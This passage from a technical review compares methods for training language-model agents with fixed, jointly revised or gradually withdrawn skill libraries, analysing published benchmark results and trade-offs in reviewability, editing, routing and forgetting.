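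In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) applied a published rule based on the effect alone to public skills, with one task for each skill. The rule wrongly removed more than half of the skills for which neither the model nor the skill yet provided the needed ability.

Zhu and colleagues compared TrackRL with plain GRPO, SkillRL and D2Skill, another method that revises its library during training. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks that a 4-billion-parameter model completed with each method. GPT-5.6-Luna wrote the skills for the three methods that use them.

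| Method | No demonstrations first: with library | Without library | Demonstrations first: with library | Without library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | – | 53.0 | – | 91.8 |
| SkillRL | 58.2 | 45.5 | 82.8 | 71.6 |
| D2Skill | 54.7 | 52.3 | 96.1 | 91.4 |
| TrackRL | 71.9 | 64.1 | 97.7 | 95.3 |

After training on demonstrations, plain GRPO did better than SkillRL, even when SkillRL had its library. Training a library jointly with an agent evidently does not guarantee a better agent. TrackRL's agent had the best score in every column, and its scores fell only slightly when the library was removed.

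An ablation on familiar tasks suggests that withholding skills at random isn't enough to teach a model to manage without them. When TrackRL kept the random withholding but never removed a skill from the library, its success rate without the library fell from 72.7 to 53.1 per cent, below plain GRPO's 58.6.

TrackRL's experiments also show that most individual skills matter little. As evidence accumulated, most estimates of utility settled near zero. Most skills that left the library were removed because it was full and they hadn't shown a benefit. Far fewer were retired or removed for being harmful.

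The measurement can also be made with a fixed library. Hu and colleagues could have estimated how much each of their 20 cards helped by sometimes showing a skill's name without its card during their GRPO stage.

### Cards as testable contracts

TrackRL can show that a card has stopped helping, but not which sentence in it is wrong. *SKILL-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes the faulty sentence easier to find by turning each skill into a contract. The contract contains the skill's purpose, procedure and version number, the conditions under which it applies, and a list of checks that a program can make on the record of a run. Some checks are compulsory, and the others add up to a score that must reach 0.7.

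After each run, the program compares the result of the contract's checks with the result of the task. The contract may be too loose if the run passed the checks but failed the task, and too strict if it failed the checks but completed the task. A language model then proposes a revision. The system accepts it only if the skill's purpose hasn't changed and the new checks predict the results of stored runs at least as well as the old ones on three measures.

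The question about Olaf Everson and Abdul Wahab Khan Tarzi shows a danger in this. A sensible contract for the grounding check would require a date of death for both men. The SearchSkill agent answered correctly without finding Everson's, so its run would count as evidence that the contract was too strict. One run wouldn't be enough to change the contract, but comparison questions offer only two answers, so lucky guesses are common, and enough of them could weaken a good rule. For search, the result should include whether the evidence supports the answer, as well as whether the answer is correct.

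Skill-V succeeded on 95.3 per cent of ALFWorld tasks with about 200 skills, compared with Skill1's 97.5 per cent with 5,000. On WebShop, Skill-V reached 85.9 per cent and Skill1 82.9. Ma and colleagues also tested the finished model with different libraries, keeping its weights fixed. Its success rate was 78.59 per cent with no skills, 88.99 per cent with the original library and 95.30 per cent with the revised one, so the revised text clearly improved performance beyond what the weights alone achieved.

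The other ablations are harder to interpret. A version that only added skills scored 68.8 per cent and one with a static library scored 73.4, which suggests that careless revision is worse than none. But both scored below the 77.6 per cent listed for GRPO with no skills. Without the test for accepting revisions, the system made 46 changes instead of 10, and success fell by 20 points to 75.0 per cent. Only nine of the 46 changes made a contract worse at predicting stored results. That seems too few to explain the whole loss, so chance differences between training runs may account for part of it.

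### Taking the skills away

In *SKILL0*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue against leaving the skills in place at all, because a model that reads its instructions on every task is following the skill without having learned it. Their method gives the model skills early in training and removes them in stages until it works with none.

SKILL0 starts with SkillRL's library, grouped into files by topic. With $N$ files and $N_S$ stages, the number of files allowed in stage $s$ is

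$$M^{(s)} = \left\lceil N \cdot \frac{N_S - s}{N_S - 1} \right\rceil$$

With six files and three stages, the stages allow 6, 3 and 0 files in turn. Every ten training steps, the program tests the current model on questions that match each file, with and without skills. It drops files that don't help and keeps the most helpful of the rest, up to the stage's limit.

The benefit of the files was small at first, then grew, and finally fell close to zero. This fits the idea that a model has to learn to use a skill before it can do without it, although the schedule was also removing the skills during the later decline.

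Withdrawing the skills gradually during training seems to matter. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 86.3 per cent of ALFWorld tasks with skills and 87.9 per cent without them. When the full set stayed available throughout training, removing it afterwards lowered success by 12.3 points. A developer who plans to delete a library after training should therefore train the model to work without it.

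SKILL0 also uses far less context. The 3-billion-parameter model needed about 380 tokens per step on ALFWorld and 180 on search questions, compared with 2,210 and 870 for SkillRL. However, much of this reduction comes from converting the history into a compressed image before the model reads it. AgentOCR, which does the same but uses no skills, also needed 380 tokens on ALFWorld. The WebShop results better isolate the effect of removing skills, because both conditions used images. There, removing the skills roughly halved the 7-billion-parameter model's context, from 890 to 460 tokens per step, without lowering accuracy, which was 71.9 per cent with skills and 74.2 per cent without.

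### What the search scores show

All three designs have published results for 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on the seven search question sets. The last column is the average without Bamboogle, calculated from the published scores.

| Agent | Skills when tested | Average of seven | Bamboogle | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, text history | None | 41.9 | 37.6 | 42.7 |
| AgentOCR, image history | None | 40.1 | 36.8 | 40.7 |
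| SearchSkill, instruct | Fixed library | 42.2 | 38.4 | 42.8 |
| SkillRL | Jointly trained library | 47.1 | 73.8 | 43.1 |
| SKILL0, image history | Removed during training | 44.4 | 66.9 | 40.6 |

Without Bamboogle, SkillRL's lead over SearchSkill shrinks from 4.9 points to 0.3, and SKILL0's lead over AgentOCR, its closest counterpart without skills, disappears. (SkillRL's seven scores average 47.5, slightly more than the published figure.)

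Xia and colleagues attribute the Bamboogle result to better guidance on questions with several steps. But 2WikiMultiHopQA also consists of such questions, and SkillRL scored 40.3 on it, compared with 43.2 for GRPO without skills. The high Bamboogle scores appear in agents that trained with SkillRL's library, so its advice may suit that benchmark unusually well. However, neither 73.8 nor 66.9 is a possible score for a single run on Bamboogle's 125 questions, because each question is worth 0.8 points. These agents may have answered a different selection of questions, or the scores may be averages of several runs.

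The table isn't a controlled comparison either. SearchSkill used smaller samples of questions, GPT-5.4 as its teacher and training questions from five sets, while SkillRL used o3 and trained on two sets. Lu and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison with 3-billion-parameter models. They reran SkillRL without its demonstrations or revision loop, so its skill library stayed fixed. This version averaged 38.9 on search questions and SKILL0 averaged 40.8, but one model read text and the other read images. No published experiment compares all three designs on search with the same model, questions and teacher, and the scores so far give no strong reason to prefer one.

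### Reading, editing, routing and new tasks

With accuracy so close, the practical differences matter more.

| | Fixed library | Jointly trained library | Absorbed skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person read what the agent relies on? | Largely, though trained habits are hidden | Partly, and the text changes until training ends | No |
| Can an operator change it without retraining? | Yes, most reliably by adding new information | Probably, but developers have rarely tested it | No |
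| What does routing cost? | An extra generation before each action (SearchSkill) | A search, and sometimes a ranking or judging step | Nothing once trained |
| What happens when tasks change? | Someone adds cards or repeats discovery | The library adapts for as long as training continues | The model needs more training and may forget |

A jointly trained library is harder to review than a fixed one, though both are text files. A person can check SearchSkill's 20 cards once, before any model trains on them. With SkillRL, someone would have to check each round of changes, or check only the final version, after the model has already learned from the earlier ones. Review is harder still with TrackRL, because retired skills disappear from the library while the model continues to behave as they described. Developers could reduce this problem by archiving retired cards with a note of when the model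 mastered them.

The effect of editing the library is uncertain for a related reason. *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026) lists six methods that train a model and a library together, including SkillRL and Skill1, and points out that all of them test the model only with the final library from training. An operator will want to edit that library, but the model may depend on its exact contents.

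Once a model has absorbed skills, the original cards remain readable, but they only record what the model was taught. The model may have learned something different, and deleting a card doesn't change the model. *LatentSkill* (2026) proposes a compromise in which each skill is stored as a separate small set of added weights. An operator can attach or detach a skill without retraining, but still can't read it.

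Absorbed skills have a clear advantage in routing because an agent doesn't need to load a skill that is already in its weights. *SkillCore* (2026) found that only 3.2 per cent of its recorded runs included a successful skill load followed by action. Good routing can also require a lot of effort. In Skill-V, a separate language model classified 29.6 per cent of the skills found by similarity as clearly unsuitable, and without this check, success on ALFWorld fell from 95.3 to 89.1 per cent.

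Absorption is weakest when a model must learn new tasks. *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) trained models on one family of skills after another, and performance on earlier skills could fall to zero within a few training steps of starting a new family. Adding a card to a library leaves the existing cards intact, although the library can go out of date. A jointly trained library stays current only while training continues. After that, the library is fixed and the model is adapted to it.

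A developer can also keep revising the cards and never train the model. *Skill-Pro* does this, partly because training is expensive and can make a model forget other abilities. It tests a proposed revision on recorded runs by checking how the new wording would change the probability of each action the model took. Revising the cards without training suits a strong model that can already follow written advice, but a 7-billion-parameter search agent probably needs some training first.

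### The best case for each design

A fixed library makes most sense when people have to approve the procedures, or when several models will share them. Reviewers can check the cards before training, and everyone knows which version the agent learned from. The search questions SearchSkill handles also fall into fairly few types, so a good library may not need much revision. However, developers can't tell during training which cards have become useless unless they withhold cards at random, as in TrackRL.

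Joint training is more attractive when training is long and the agent keeps meeting situations that its first library didn't cover. The evidence for it is stronger on household tasks and shopping than on search. Joint training also depends on careful maintenance of the library, since Skill-V's add-only version did worse than its static one, and TrackRL lost most of its advantage without a measure for each skill. A developer who chooses this design should save the library and the weights together at every revision, so that an operator can restore both.

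For a stable task that an agent performs millions of times, absorbing the skill into the model takes the least compute to run. "Find the city before the mayor" is a good candidate because it is general, unlikely to change and easy for a model to learn. Absorption is poorly suited to a company's rule about which policy register to consult, since the company may change the rule next month and will want to check whether the agent followed it.

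These designs can also be combined. A search agent could learn through training the general habits of splitting questions and following chains, and keep a short library for local facts, exceptions and checks that people want to inspect. SearchSkill may already do part of this, since its agent kept splitting questions after Hu and colleagues emptied the library. To test the combination, a developer could continue training four copies of one trained SearchSkill agent, one with the library fixed, one with it revised, one with it withdrawn, and one with everything but the local cards withdrawn. Each copy would then answer the same questions before and after an operator changed one of the company's rules.
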